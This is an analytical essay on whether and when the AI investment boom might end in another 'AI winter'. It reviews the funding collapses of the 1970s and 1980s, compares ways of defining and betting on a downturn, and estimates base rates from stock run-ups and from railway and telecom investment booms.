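# Forecasting the next AI winter: what could cut investment in AI, and whether the timing can be predicted

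## What an AI winter is and how the earlier ones came about

An AI winter is a long decline in funding for, and interest in, artificial intelligence. Researchers were using the phrase by 1984. It was modeled on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists expected after a nuclear war. Historians usually count two AI winters: one from about 1974 to 1980, and another that began around 1987 and lasted through the 1990s. Each followed a period of generous funding and large promises. The boom of the 2020s has brought the phrase back. By early December 2026, AI spending was at a record high, AI shares had fallen sharply, and people were seriously asking whether another winter was near.

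A forecast needs a tighter definition, so from here on an AI winter means a large fall in AI funding that covers most of the field and lasts for years. A fall in AI share prices is only a correction, and may leave spending unchanged. The collapse of a single branch of AI doesn't count either if the money moves to a related branch. The technology doesn't have to fail for a winter to occur, because funders have abandoned methods that later succeeded.

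People who expect a winter often say that AI is in a bubble, meaning that asset prices are higher than the assets' expected future income can justify. Investors can disagree about this for years because nobody can observe expected income directly. A bubble may end in nothing worse than a correction.

A vulnerability is a lasting condition that makes a downturn possible, such as heavy debt or dependence on a single customer. A trigger is the event that turns that condition into a downturn, such as a lender refusing to renew a loan, or a new official taking over a research budget and disliking what it funds. Outsiders can often see a vulnerability years ahead, but triggers mostly come without warning, so someone who correctly identifies a weakness can still be far off about when the downturn will come.

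### Government money and the cuts of the 1970s

For its first two decades, AI research depended on public money, most of it military. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a Communications of the ACM column, attributes this to the field's small size and its costs. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, and they needed large, expensive computers and had no product to sell. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review or a promise of specific results. This suited the researchers, but it made their funding depend on the decisions of a few offices.

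Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose its funding. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for about a decade of work on translating Russian documents by computer. In April 1964 their joint group set up a panel of outside experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee decided at the outset to judge machine translation by whether it cut costs, improved performance or met an operational need, and to ignore its intellectual interest.

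Machine translation did badly on that test. The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 on contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers needed about twice as long to get through uncorrected machine output, so a human translation was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. In November 1966 the committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

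Spending on machine translation was small by later standards. In *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1966 report, the committee put it at about $20 million over ten years, slightly more than the government then spent on translation in a single year. Hutchins went through the appendix and thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the committee's total included conferences, work abroad and a good deal of computer equipment. Writing in *Science* soon after the report, Nelson (1967) could list only a few American institutions with projects still running. Substantial US funding did not return for about twenty years.

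Hutchins also warns against attributing the decline in machine translation research to ALPAC alone. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, before the committee reported, and the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee also wanted the government to keep supporting broader research on language and computers. Sponsors had begun to lose patience before they requested the report, which then gave them a respectable reason to withdraw.

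In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, faced a growing number of applications for AI research, and the AI group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's report was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. Lighthill spent about two months on it and charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days of work.

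The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from four other scientists. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both were respectable, if often disappointing. Category B was a "bridge" between them, built mainly around general-purpose robots, and he found little progress there and no good reason to fund more work. Since category B was what made AI a single subject, his criticism came close to denying that the subject existed. He also argued that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew so fast with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly helped.

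Lighthill's report may not have been fully independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used archival papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects that steer with the council's worries about cost. Haigh argues more bluntly that the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Whatever the motive, confidence in AI collapsed across the British academic establishment, including in the council. The next major effort began with a review meeting in September 1982, which led to Alvey, a £350 million government computing programme.

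In the United States, the funding cuts had a political origin. Congress was uneasy after the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA replaced its open-ended grants with contracts that carried conditions. In 1974 it cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. The agency had hoped for a system that a pilot could talk to, but the system it received understood English only if the words came in a particular order.

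These events probably do not amount to a winter, and Haigh thinks they do not. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers at the time, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" kept becoming more common in print. Haigh suspects that the elite laboratories suffered and that their researchers' memoirs shaped the accepted history of the whole field. The argument is not conclusive, because membership figures don't measure funding and Haigh gives no figures for funding over time. Still, by the definition above, the 1970s look like two severe local collapses, in American machine translation and British AI, along with tighter funding at a few American laboratories. Forecasters who rely on past winters therefore have one firm case and one arguable one.

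### Expert systems, Lisp machines and Strategic Computing

The firmly established case began with a product that companies wanted to buy, the expert system, which is a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote the answers as if-then rules, tested them on cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program got one wrong. The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned a customer's order into a correct list of parts. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, that DEC boasted XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

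Corporations and governments then put money into AI. By 1985 corporations were spending over a billion dollars a year on it, mostly on in-house departments, and Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, compares the rush of start-ups to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Governments invested in response to Japan, whose trade ministry had set aside $850 million in 1981 for a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason and converse. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with expert systems, campaigned, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which would cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its managers promised Congress military applications, with a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. The plan assumed that existing methods needed only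 faster hardware to be used on a large scale.

Three things then went wrong within a few years of one another, and they had rather different causes.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain. Companies bought them to save on experts, but then had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date, at wages the boom had driven up. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, which were the most celebrated in the world. Few firms could afford a staff that size. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as ambitious laboratory prototypes and reached the market through start-ups close to universities. Relational databases became standard in every large company and made Oracle rich, but most buyers of expert systems never developed the skills to use them well.

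The hardware makers lost their market to cheaper computers, and disappointment with AI had little to do with it. AI programmers mostly wrote in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both from MIT, sold costly workstations with processors designed for it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun and others ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, so even a customer who was happy with Lisp could have no reason to buy a Lisp machine. A market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year. By the early 1990s most of the specialist firms had failed, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the business.

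Strategic Computing's managers chose to end it. Jack Schwarz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, regarded expert systems as merely clever programming and cut the AI budget deeply. At the end of that year, the agency gave up on the land vehicle. Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure on the program, and DARPA's leaders moved the computing money towards high-performance numerical machines. They did not carefully separate successes from failures when they made the cuts. Speech recognition, for example, had made good progress, and the vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

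The period that followed fits the definition much better than the 1970s do. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its peak, and between 1995 and 2010 no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in the field. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that in 1993–95 the profession was still worried about a winter. The slump was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

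### The warning of 1984

Three years before the Lisp machine market collapsed, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on whether a collapse was coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. The panel is the closest the field has come to a successful early warning, but the usual account of it is wrong.

The transcript does not contain the chain reaction which that retelling attributes to the panellists, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, the press frightens the funders, and serious research stops. Roger Schank of Yale, the most pessimistic panellist, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He expected the trouble to start in business. Large companies such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train people to staff them,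 and he predicted that those groups would produce less than their employers expected. The presidents of the companies would then go over the heads of the research managers and complain to people around the Secretary of Defense, and government money would be lost as well. Schank added that the technology might be able to deliver but take longer than the companies would wait.

Drew McDermott, also of Yale, had opened the session with a worst case set "five years from now", in 1989. In it, Strategic Computing collapses when its vehicles fail to drive; the Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan gets out of computing; every start-up fails and the big companies lose interest; and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Most of this happened. Work on the land vehicle ended in late 1987, most of the Lisp companies were gone by the early 1990s, the Fifth Generation ended in 1992 short of its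 goals, and researchers did rename their work. The scenario was too pessimistic only in that Japan stayed in computing and some start-ups survived.

But McDermott told the audience that he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely. He used the five-year timeframe to tell a story rather than to forecast a date.

The other speakers were even less worried. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk" in which the bubble shrank without bursting. John McDermott, XCON's designer, described four kinds of false expectation that customers might hold, but saw no reason for any of them to make people withdraw money. He thought customers would learn what the technology could do and carry on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA made the most accurate commercial forecast, predicting a shakeout "in the not too distant future" among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies.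 But he expected government funding to hold or rise. When an audience member raised the speech-recognition project of the 1970s, he replied that most of DARPA's AI programme had survived that episode, which supports Haigh's view, and that there was no chance of a repeat. Ohlander was the speaker best placed to know DARPA's intentions, but the agency's deep cuts began three years later.

So McDermott and colleagues clearly saw the field's vulnerabilities, which were inflated expectations, undertrained corporate teams, and dependence on one agency. They did not foresee the triggers. Nobody on the panel mentioned cheap general-purpose workstations, the cost of keeping an expert system's rules current, or the possibility that DARPA might appoint an office head who disliked AI. Nobody gave a probability or a date that could later be scored, so a listener convinced by the panel in the summer of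 1984 would have had good reason to be careful but no way of knowing whether that meant for one year or ten.

### Hendler's argument that the causes had to coincide

In his 2008 editorial *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that the AI winter of the 1980s came from several conditions occurring together rather than from a single failure. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) sets out his reasoning. American funders had cut AI research in the 1970s, on grounds like Lighthill's, but the damage took five to ten years to show because projects already approved ran to completion. Meanwhile, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where less was working, so the field got little credit for its achievements. AI hardware also suddenly became cheap, which disrupted a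 field organized around the few who could afford it.

The 1984 transcript, from the middle of the boom, supports Hendler's claim that AI researchers disowned expert systems. Schank described turning away a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems, and insisted that such programs were derivatives of AI and should not be confused with it. Chandrasekaran said useful commercial systems were one-tenth AI and nine-tenths something else, and thought the field might be better off if they were spun off. Three years later, DARPA's new computing chief had much the same opinion of them, and by then few people in the field had a stake in defending them.

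The point about cheap hardware is also sound. The delayed effect of the 1970s cuts is harder to accept. Cuts made around 1974 with a lag of five to ten years should have hurt AI between 1979 and 1984, but the field was growing fast then and DARPA was funding it heavily from 1983. The timing is more plausible if the cuts led to a shortage of trained researchers, and Schank did complain that there was more research money than researchers to spend it. However, that mechanism is a guess, and SIGART's membership figures don't fit it well.

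If Hendler is broadly right that winters come from several conditions combining, one piece of bad news, even a large one, is weak evidence that a winter is close. A forecaster has to ask how many of the conditions are present together, and Wilson points out that judging whether they hold today is quite subjective. In 2008, Hendler thought another winter was avoidable if the field acted. No winter came, and funding climbed steeply from about 2012. Since nobody can say whether the field did what he asked, the outcome neither confirms nor refutes his forecast.

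### Who pays now

In both earlier AI winters, a government agency provided much of the funding, and a handful of officials could withdraw it. Today a few companies and their lenders pay for most of the field. The largest are the hyperscalers, which operate the biggest cloud data centres and include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Most of their AI spending is capital expenditure, or money for long-lived assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. This capital expenditure runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

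How long a company can keep that up depends first on its free cash flow, the cash its operations generate minus capital expenditure. A company whose operations bring in $100 billion and which spends $70 billion on data centres has $30 billion of free cash flow. If it spends $120 billion instead, free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow. While free cash flow is positive, managers can wait out a disappointing year or two without anyone else's approval, which no AI laboratory could do in 1974 or 1987. Once it turns negative, lenders' willingness to wait starts to matter as much as the managers' own.

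The change also means that disappointed companies could cut research money directly, because they now control the budget. In 1984, Schank worried that such companies would complain to the Pentagon and that research money would then dry up.

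## Choosing the event to forecast

Publicly traded companies now pay for much of AI, so recent forecasts of a downturn are often about share prices or revenue. Some don't specify a measure. The first forecast in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) was that the AI bubble would "deflate — or actually pop", and its author, Jasper Jackson, thought a crash highly likely. AI shares are down and spending is at a record, so readers can say the forecast came true or failed depending on whether they took it to be about shares or spending.

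To avoid this, a forecaster has to state what must fall, how far, for how long, and by what date. Each choice can change the probability severalfold.

### A bet on revenue

In the spring of 2025, a critic of the AI companies who writes online as Remmelt offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. He would pay $3,125 if it didn't and collect $25,000 if it did. He hadn't yet defined a crash, so he asked his readers whether it should mean a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% slump in chatbot subscriptions, or data-centre operators being unable to cover their debts, or whether readers should decide by majority vote. One replied that quoting odds without a threshold was confused.

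Another reader suggested comparing AI with the rest of the economy, so that a general recession wouldn't count. Remmelt declined because he wanted a hedge and didn't care what weakened the companies. He preferred to measure the money flowing into the developers of large models, and thought share prices were a poor guide to it.

The terms he reached in May 2025 with Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced market trader, used neither measure. They settled on revenue, because three prominent companies had revenue figures that outsiders could check. Remmelt would win if at least two of these things happened:

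- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or in 2026.
- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had revenue below $400 million in 2025 or in 2026.
- Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the fourth of 2026.

Remmelt staked $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000, so he would break even if the chance of a crash was 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%. He put the chance at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Abramovitch put it at about 4%, which gave him an expected gain of $3,800.

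The terms fit Remmelt's theory badly. He thought a crash would most plausibly come from investors and that subscription revenue might mostly survive it, so he could have been right about the crash and still lost the bet. The thresholds were also very low. Anthropic's revenue was already running at $1 billion a year in January 2025, fast enough to pass $400 million before the end of May, so the 2025 half of that condition was nearly impossible to meet when the two men agreed on it. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times its threshold. By early 2026 both companies had also passed their thresholds for that year. Abramovitch had then won whatever happened to Nvidia, and he asked for his money with most of the year left, months before AI shares fell.

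Remmelt guessed a 40% chance of a crash before there were any criteria, and said he would go lower once the outcome depended on a few measures. He gave 25% for the agreed terms and later about one in eight, at which point he expected to lose $1,250 on average. Growing revenue explains some of the later drop. The earlier drop looks mostly due to how a crash was defined, since the agreed terms gave him more time for one than he had first asked for, which should have raised his estimate.

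### Lists of events and indexes

Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, has a contract on whether the AI bubble will burst by the end of 2026. A winning share pays one dollar, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. The bubble counts as burst only if at least three listed events, such as a 50% fall in Nvidia's share price, happen within 90 days.

Requiring three events makes sense if Hendler was right that winters come from several conditions together, and it prevents a scandal at one company from deciding the outcome. This nearly mattered in November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia. The company's shares closed at $125.53 on November 20, which was 47% below their October high according to Richter (2026), *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*. A fall to about $118, half that high, would have counted as one event, and the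 contract would still have needed two more.

The 90-day window is harder to defend. It suits a panic, but the one firmly established AI winter developed over several years. A slump that slow could do enormous damage without three of the listed events ever falling within the same 90 days.

The contract stood at 20.4% on June 16, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026). By October 10 Polymarket was advertising 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Most of the drop can be explained by the shorter time remaining, rather than by traders becoming more confident in AI. The year had 198 days left on June 16 and 82 on October 10. If the risk per day had stayed the same, the probability would have fallen from 20.4% to 1 − 0.796^(82/198), or about 9%. The other three points may mean very little because the market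 was so small. In June it had 235 traders and about $15,000 available to trade against, so one determined buyer could have moved the price.

24/7 Wall St. also misread the price as a 94% chance that the "AI trade" would hold through December. A trader who bets against a burst still wins if Nvidia's shares halve and only one other listed event occurs. CryptoSlate more carefully took the June price to mean that AI would probably avoid an industry-wide downturn, whatever happened to valuations. Nvidia's shares had peaked four days before the 6% figure appeared, so an investor who relied on 24/7 Wall St.'s reading would have kept the shares through most of a 50% fall.

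Even a detailed list leaves room for argument about whether an event happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. Its rules covered his being prevented from fulfilling his duties, which, taken literally, might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. At Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases, while its rival Polymarket uses a far more complicated procedure. Anyone who reads a market price as a probability therefore also relies on a guess about how somebody will apply the rules.

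Another way to combine several signs is to add them into one number. In June 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a user's question about where such an index would stand at the end of 2021 (Anthony, 2018, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*). The combined forecast of the 79 participants was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Without the formula, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether money left the field or whether an error of 0.132 is large. A rise in one component can also cancel a fall in another, so an index can hide the change a forecaster wants to know about.

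Metaculus also has a plainer question, on total yearly investment in AI companies worldwide. Its forecasters expect $632 billion for 2025 and $1.94 trillion for 2032, in 2021 dollars. This is much closer to what is needed to forecast a winter, but it doesn't cover the years between. Investment could halve in 2028, stay low for two years, and still reach $1.94 trillion in 2032.

### Share prices and newspaper verdicts

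Share prices are convenient because they are public and change daily. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market called *AI bubble pops in 2026* that can resolve to "yes" in two ways. One is a sustained fall of at least 20% within three months in seven large technology stocks, including Apple and Tesla, which sell a great deal besides AI. The other is a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, if the major financial press blames an AI bubble.

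The second route depends on what journalists think caused the fall, and they often report several causes. When the Nasdaq briefly fell 20% below its recent high on November 25, The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported doubts about AI spending alongside rising interest rates, new tariffs and the scandal at Nvidia. Two honest judges could settle the prediction market differently on that evidence.

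RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question that a user proposed to a forecasting platform, set the threshold for a burst at a 30% fall in the value of companies "such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." Anthropic had no public share price at the time, and the "etc." leaves the list open. According to the proposal, a burst might not be clear until six to twelve months afterwards, which is a difficulty for any definition meant to separate a lasting decline from a bad quarter.

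Some forecasters have relied on general opinion instead of choosing a measure. One survey asked about a future period "commonly referred to" as an AI winter, and a separate proposal would have let newspapers such as the *Financial Times* decide whether there was a bubble. These definitions match how people use the words, but Haigh and other historians still disagree about whether the 1970s were a winter, so a forecast defined this way could remain unresolved after fifty years.

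### Four hard cases

The table compares three kinds of test in four situations where it isn't obvious whether a winter has begun. Its investment test is met if total yearly spending falls by at least half.

| Situation | Share prices | Revenue, as in the bet | Yearly investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares crash while spending sets a record | Winter | No winter | No winter |
| Money moves from one kind of AI company to another | Depends on the companies chosen | Depends on the companies chosen | No winter, if the total includes both |
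| Chips become much cheaper and spending falls | Probably a winter | No winter on Nvidia's sales alone | Winter, if spending halves |
| Governments order a pause | Probably a winter | Perhaps no winter for a year or more | Winter, if spending halves |

The first situation, a correction without a cut in spending, resembles late 2026. A company with positive free cash flow can keep building data centres however far its shares fall. Falling share prices are a useful warning because they may well lead to spending cuts later, but a forecaster who counts the fall itself as a winter will announce some winters in which spending is never cut.

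Money moving within AI is a harder case, because share prices can fall as a result of AI's success. In February 2026 investors sold shares in software companies for fear that language models would replace their products, and Fortune (2026) cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that the sell-off had erased some $2 trillion of market value. Realtid's *AI-bubblan kan spricka* (2026) summarises the strategist Dhaval Joshi's view that AI is a rolling series of bubbles, with capital inflating one AI-related sector and then moving on to the next. If he is right, someone who tracks a single sector will see several winters even if the total across sectors never has one. The total is the better guide here, because it shows whether money left AI or only moved between sectors.

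Measuring money has a real weakness: when chips get cheaper, spending can fall even as computing power grows. Suppose the price of a chip falls by 60% and companies respond by buying 25% more chips. Spending falls to 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 of its earlier level, although the field has more computing power. Investors feared something like this in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a competitive model didn't need huge numbers of the most advanced chips. The fears proved unfounded, as Business Novinite's *6 плашещи прогнози за AI през 2026 г* notes, and the sell-off was brief.

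One remedy would be to measure computing capacity instead, but capacity is a poor measure of a funding collapse because data centres keep running after companies stop building new ones. It is better to keep the test about money and report capacity next to it. If spending halves while capacity grows as fast as before, the chip industry is in trouble, but AI research may be doing very well. Another Metaculus question covers capacity. Its forecast for the start of 2028 was the equivalent of 64.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, though only three people had contributed and their range ran from 33.5 million to 108 million.

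Forecasters have to decide whether a pause ordered by governments counts as an AI winter. Bettors on Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* gave a 24% chance to a deliberate winter by 2031. That market tracks capability rather than investment. It requires significant action intended to pause AI and an apparent halt in progress of at least 12 months, and the decision will be subjective under its rules. A ban on training larger models could meet those conditions while companies kept building data centres to serve existing customers, so a winter in this sense could coincide with record spending. Funding for new machines could also end while research continued on existing ones.

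It seems best to count any collapse in funding, whatever its cause, because the judge then doesn't have to separate political causes from economic ones when both are present. Remmelt reached the same conclusion for his own reasons. A forecaster who cares only about the economics can give a second probability that assumes no government intervenes.

### A halving that lasts two years

From here on, an AI winter means that yearly AI investment falls at least 50% below its peak and stays there for at least two years. For example, if worldwide investment peaks at $800 billion, it has to be $400 billion or less, adjusted for inflation, in each of two consecutive calendar years. The winter starts in the first of those years. Each forecast also needs a deadline, such as "starting by the end of 2030".

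Investment here means spending on AI data centres, chips and research, counted when the money is spent. It excludes the money that investors put into AI companies, because including it would count some money twice. This matters because of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, counting both steps gives $20 billion of investment for $10 billion worth of chips. Counting both would exaggerate the boom while companies were making such deals and the bust when they stopped.

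Erich Grunewald used the same 50% threshold in *The prospect of an AI winter*, where he gave a 5% chance that yearly global investment would fall that far by 2030. He didn't count a decline in excitement as a winter unless funding declined too, and he set no minimum duration. One reader put the chance of the same event above 30%, but objected that the dot-com crash would probably have qualified too, and nobody calls the years after it an "internet winter", because internet use kept growing. Since both forecasts are for the same event, they differ on how likely it is rather than on what counts as a winter.

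A high threshold also makes errors in the data matter less. Companies have no standard way of separating AI from their other capital expenditure, so estimates of total AI spending could easily be off by 10 or 20%. An error of that size could create or hide a 20% decline, but it would rarely make a modest decline look like a halving. Construction spending is also uneven, and a company that has just finished several large data centres may spend a quarter less the next year without having lost interest in AI.

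The main argument against a 50% threshold is that investment has grown so fast. Metaculus forecasters put the 2023 figure at $168 billion, so half of their 2025 figure of $632 billion would still be nearly twice the level of two years earlier. Researchers who remember 2023 might find it odd to call that a winter, though companies would still feel the fall, since they would have hired, borrowed and signed contracts on the assumption of further growth. The threshold also excludes some serious declines. A 40% fall that lasted five years would probably do more harm than a 50% fall that lasted two, and start-ups or university laboratories could lose most of their funding while spending by the hyperscalers kept the total up.

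There is also no good way to check the threshold against the past. Histories of the 1980s give figures for particular programmes and markets but no yearly total for the whole field, so even the winter that began around 1987 might narrowly miss the threshold.

The two-year minimum is a compromise. A single bad year can come from a credit freeze or a late generation of chips, after which companies place the orders they had postponed. A longer minimum would be closer to the slump that began around 1987 and would deal better with the dot-com objection, but it would make forecasts nearly useless for people who have to decide soon. Even with a two-year minimum, a winter that began in 2027 would have to last through 2028, so nobody could confirm it before early 2029.

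## Estimating how often investment booms end in long busts

Before studying the details of a case, a forecaster can ask how similar cases turned out. These cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If three out of ten comparable booms ended in a long bust, the starting probability for the next one is 30%, which the details can then raise or lower. Choosing a base rate for the AI boom is difficult because it belongs to several classes with different base rates. It is a period in the history of AI, a steep rise in an industry's share prices, and a very large construction programme.

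When the reference class is a run of years, the base rate is a hazard rate, the chance that the event begins in a given year if it has not already begun. If that chance is h every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − h)^n. The chance that the event begins at some point in those n years is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^n.

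### Two winters in 70 years

AI became a named field in 1956, and on the usual count two winters have begun in the 70 years since. That is a rate of 2/70, or about 2.9% a year. A forecast to the end of 2030 covers four full years, so at that rate the chance of another winter beginning in that time is 1 − 0.971^4, or about 11%.

This slightly understates the risk, because a winter can't begin while another is under way. The count should exclude the years from 1974 to 1980 and the second winter, although the end of the second winter is hard to date. If it ended in 1993, there were 58 years in which a winter could have begun, and the chance of one beginning within four years is about 13%. If it ended in 2000, there were 51 such years, and the chance is about 15%. If Haigh is right that the 1970s weren't a winter, there has been only one winter, and the chance drops to about 6%.

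None of these figures is very reliable. Even if AI winters occur at random at a fixed rate, two in 70 years is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 10% a year at the 95% confidence level. The chance of a winter within four years could then be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

The fixed rate is doubtful too, because the 70 years include long stretches, such as the early 2000s, when AI had little funding to lose. Another method is to count booms instead of years. AI had two booms before the present one, in the 1960s and the 1980s, and a winter followed each. That gives a base rate of two out of two, but it doesn't show when the next winter would start. The same history can therefore support an estimate of 11% within four years or near certainty at some point.

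### Industries whose shares doubled

Share prices offer many more cases. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) responded to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. They searched US stock returns from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had returned at least 100% in two years, both before and after subtracting the market's return. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a drawdown (a fall from a peak to a later low) of at least 40% within the next two years.

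Greenwood and colleagues found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 (53%) crashed. The figure for an average industry in an average two-year period was 14%. Steeper run-ups crashed more often, with 20% crashing when the threshold was a 50% gain and 80% when it was 150%. They also found 107 run-ups of at least 100% in other countries, of which 53 crashed.

Fama was still partly right. Across all 40 US run-ups, the average return over the following two years was about zero, because the industries that didn't crash gained 46%, offsetting the losses in those that did. Even the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked, so an investor who sold as soon as they spotted the danger would often have missed months of gains.

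Crashes were more likely when volatility had been rising, many companies in the industry were issuing shares, the price rise was accelerating, younger firms were leading it, and the whole stock market was expensive. Heavy trading didn't help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. Neither did sales growth in the US data, and in the other countries high sales growth tended to come before poor returns. This matters for AI because people usually answer talk of a bubble by pointing out that revenue is growing very fast.

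The 40 cases are not all independent, so they contain less information than 40 separate booms would. Four are computer and electronics industries in the late 1990s, which all belonged to the dot-com boom, and several more date from the late 1920s. A forecaster who counted AI chips, data centres, models and applications as separate cases would likewise be counting one boom several times. For investors, it is still sensible to judge these layers separately, as Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, because some have solid revenue and others mostly have hopes of earning it.

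A more serious limitation is that Greenwood and colleagues measured crashes in stock prices, which a forecaster of AI winters would call corrections. They didn't record whether companies then cut investment. The probability of a winter is their 53% multiplied by the fraction of crashes that lead to a lasting halving of investment, which gives 13% if that fraction is one in four and 27% if it is one in two. AI stocks have already fallen sharply, so this unknown fraction now matters more than the 53%.

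### Railways and telecoms

Records of past infrastructure booms do measure investment. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives the cumulative capital invested in British railways for each year from 1830 to 1860, and yearly spending is the difference between consecutive totals. USTelecom's *2021 Broadband Capex Report* (2022) gives yearly investment in American telephone, cable and wireless networks back to 1996. The amounts below are not adjusted for inflation.

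| Boom | Peak spending | Lowest spending | Years below half the peak | Peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | £10.6 million (1840) | £5.1 million (1843), down 52% | 1 | 1845 |
| British railways, 1840s | £41 million (1847) | £7 million (1851), down 82% | At least 11 | 1860s |
| US telecoms | $118.1 billion (2000) | $57.0 billion (2003), down 52% | 2 | Not by 2024 |

The bust of the 1840s was by far the worst. At the peak, private investors, most of them individuals, were putting about 7% of Britain's GDP into railways. Yearly spending stayed below £16 million from 1850 to 1860, and seems to have recovered only with another mania in the 1860s. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) estimates that this second mania was about as large as the one in the 1840s in real capital investment.

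Railway share prices began falling long before spending did. They fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), but spending peaked in 1847. Railways took years to build after Parliament approved them, and shareholders preferred finishing a line that would earn a little to abandoning it and earning nothing. Record AI spending in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that companies will ignore the fall in AI share prices.

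The railway boom of the 1830s turned out very differently. In 1843 spending was less than half its peak, and an observer might well have concluded that railways were finished as an investment. Four years later spending was eight times its 1843 level. Because it was below half the peak for only one year, the bust would not count as a winter under the two-year rule. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the 1830s boom as a wildly speculative mania that nevertheless made money for investors.

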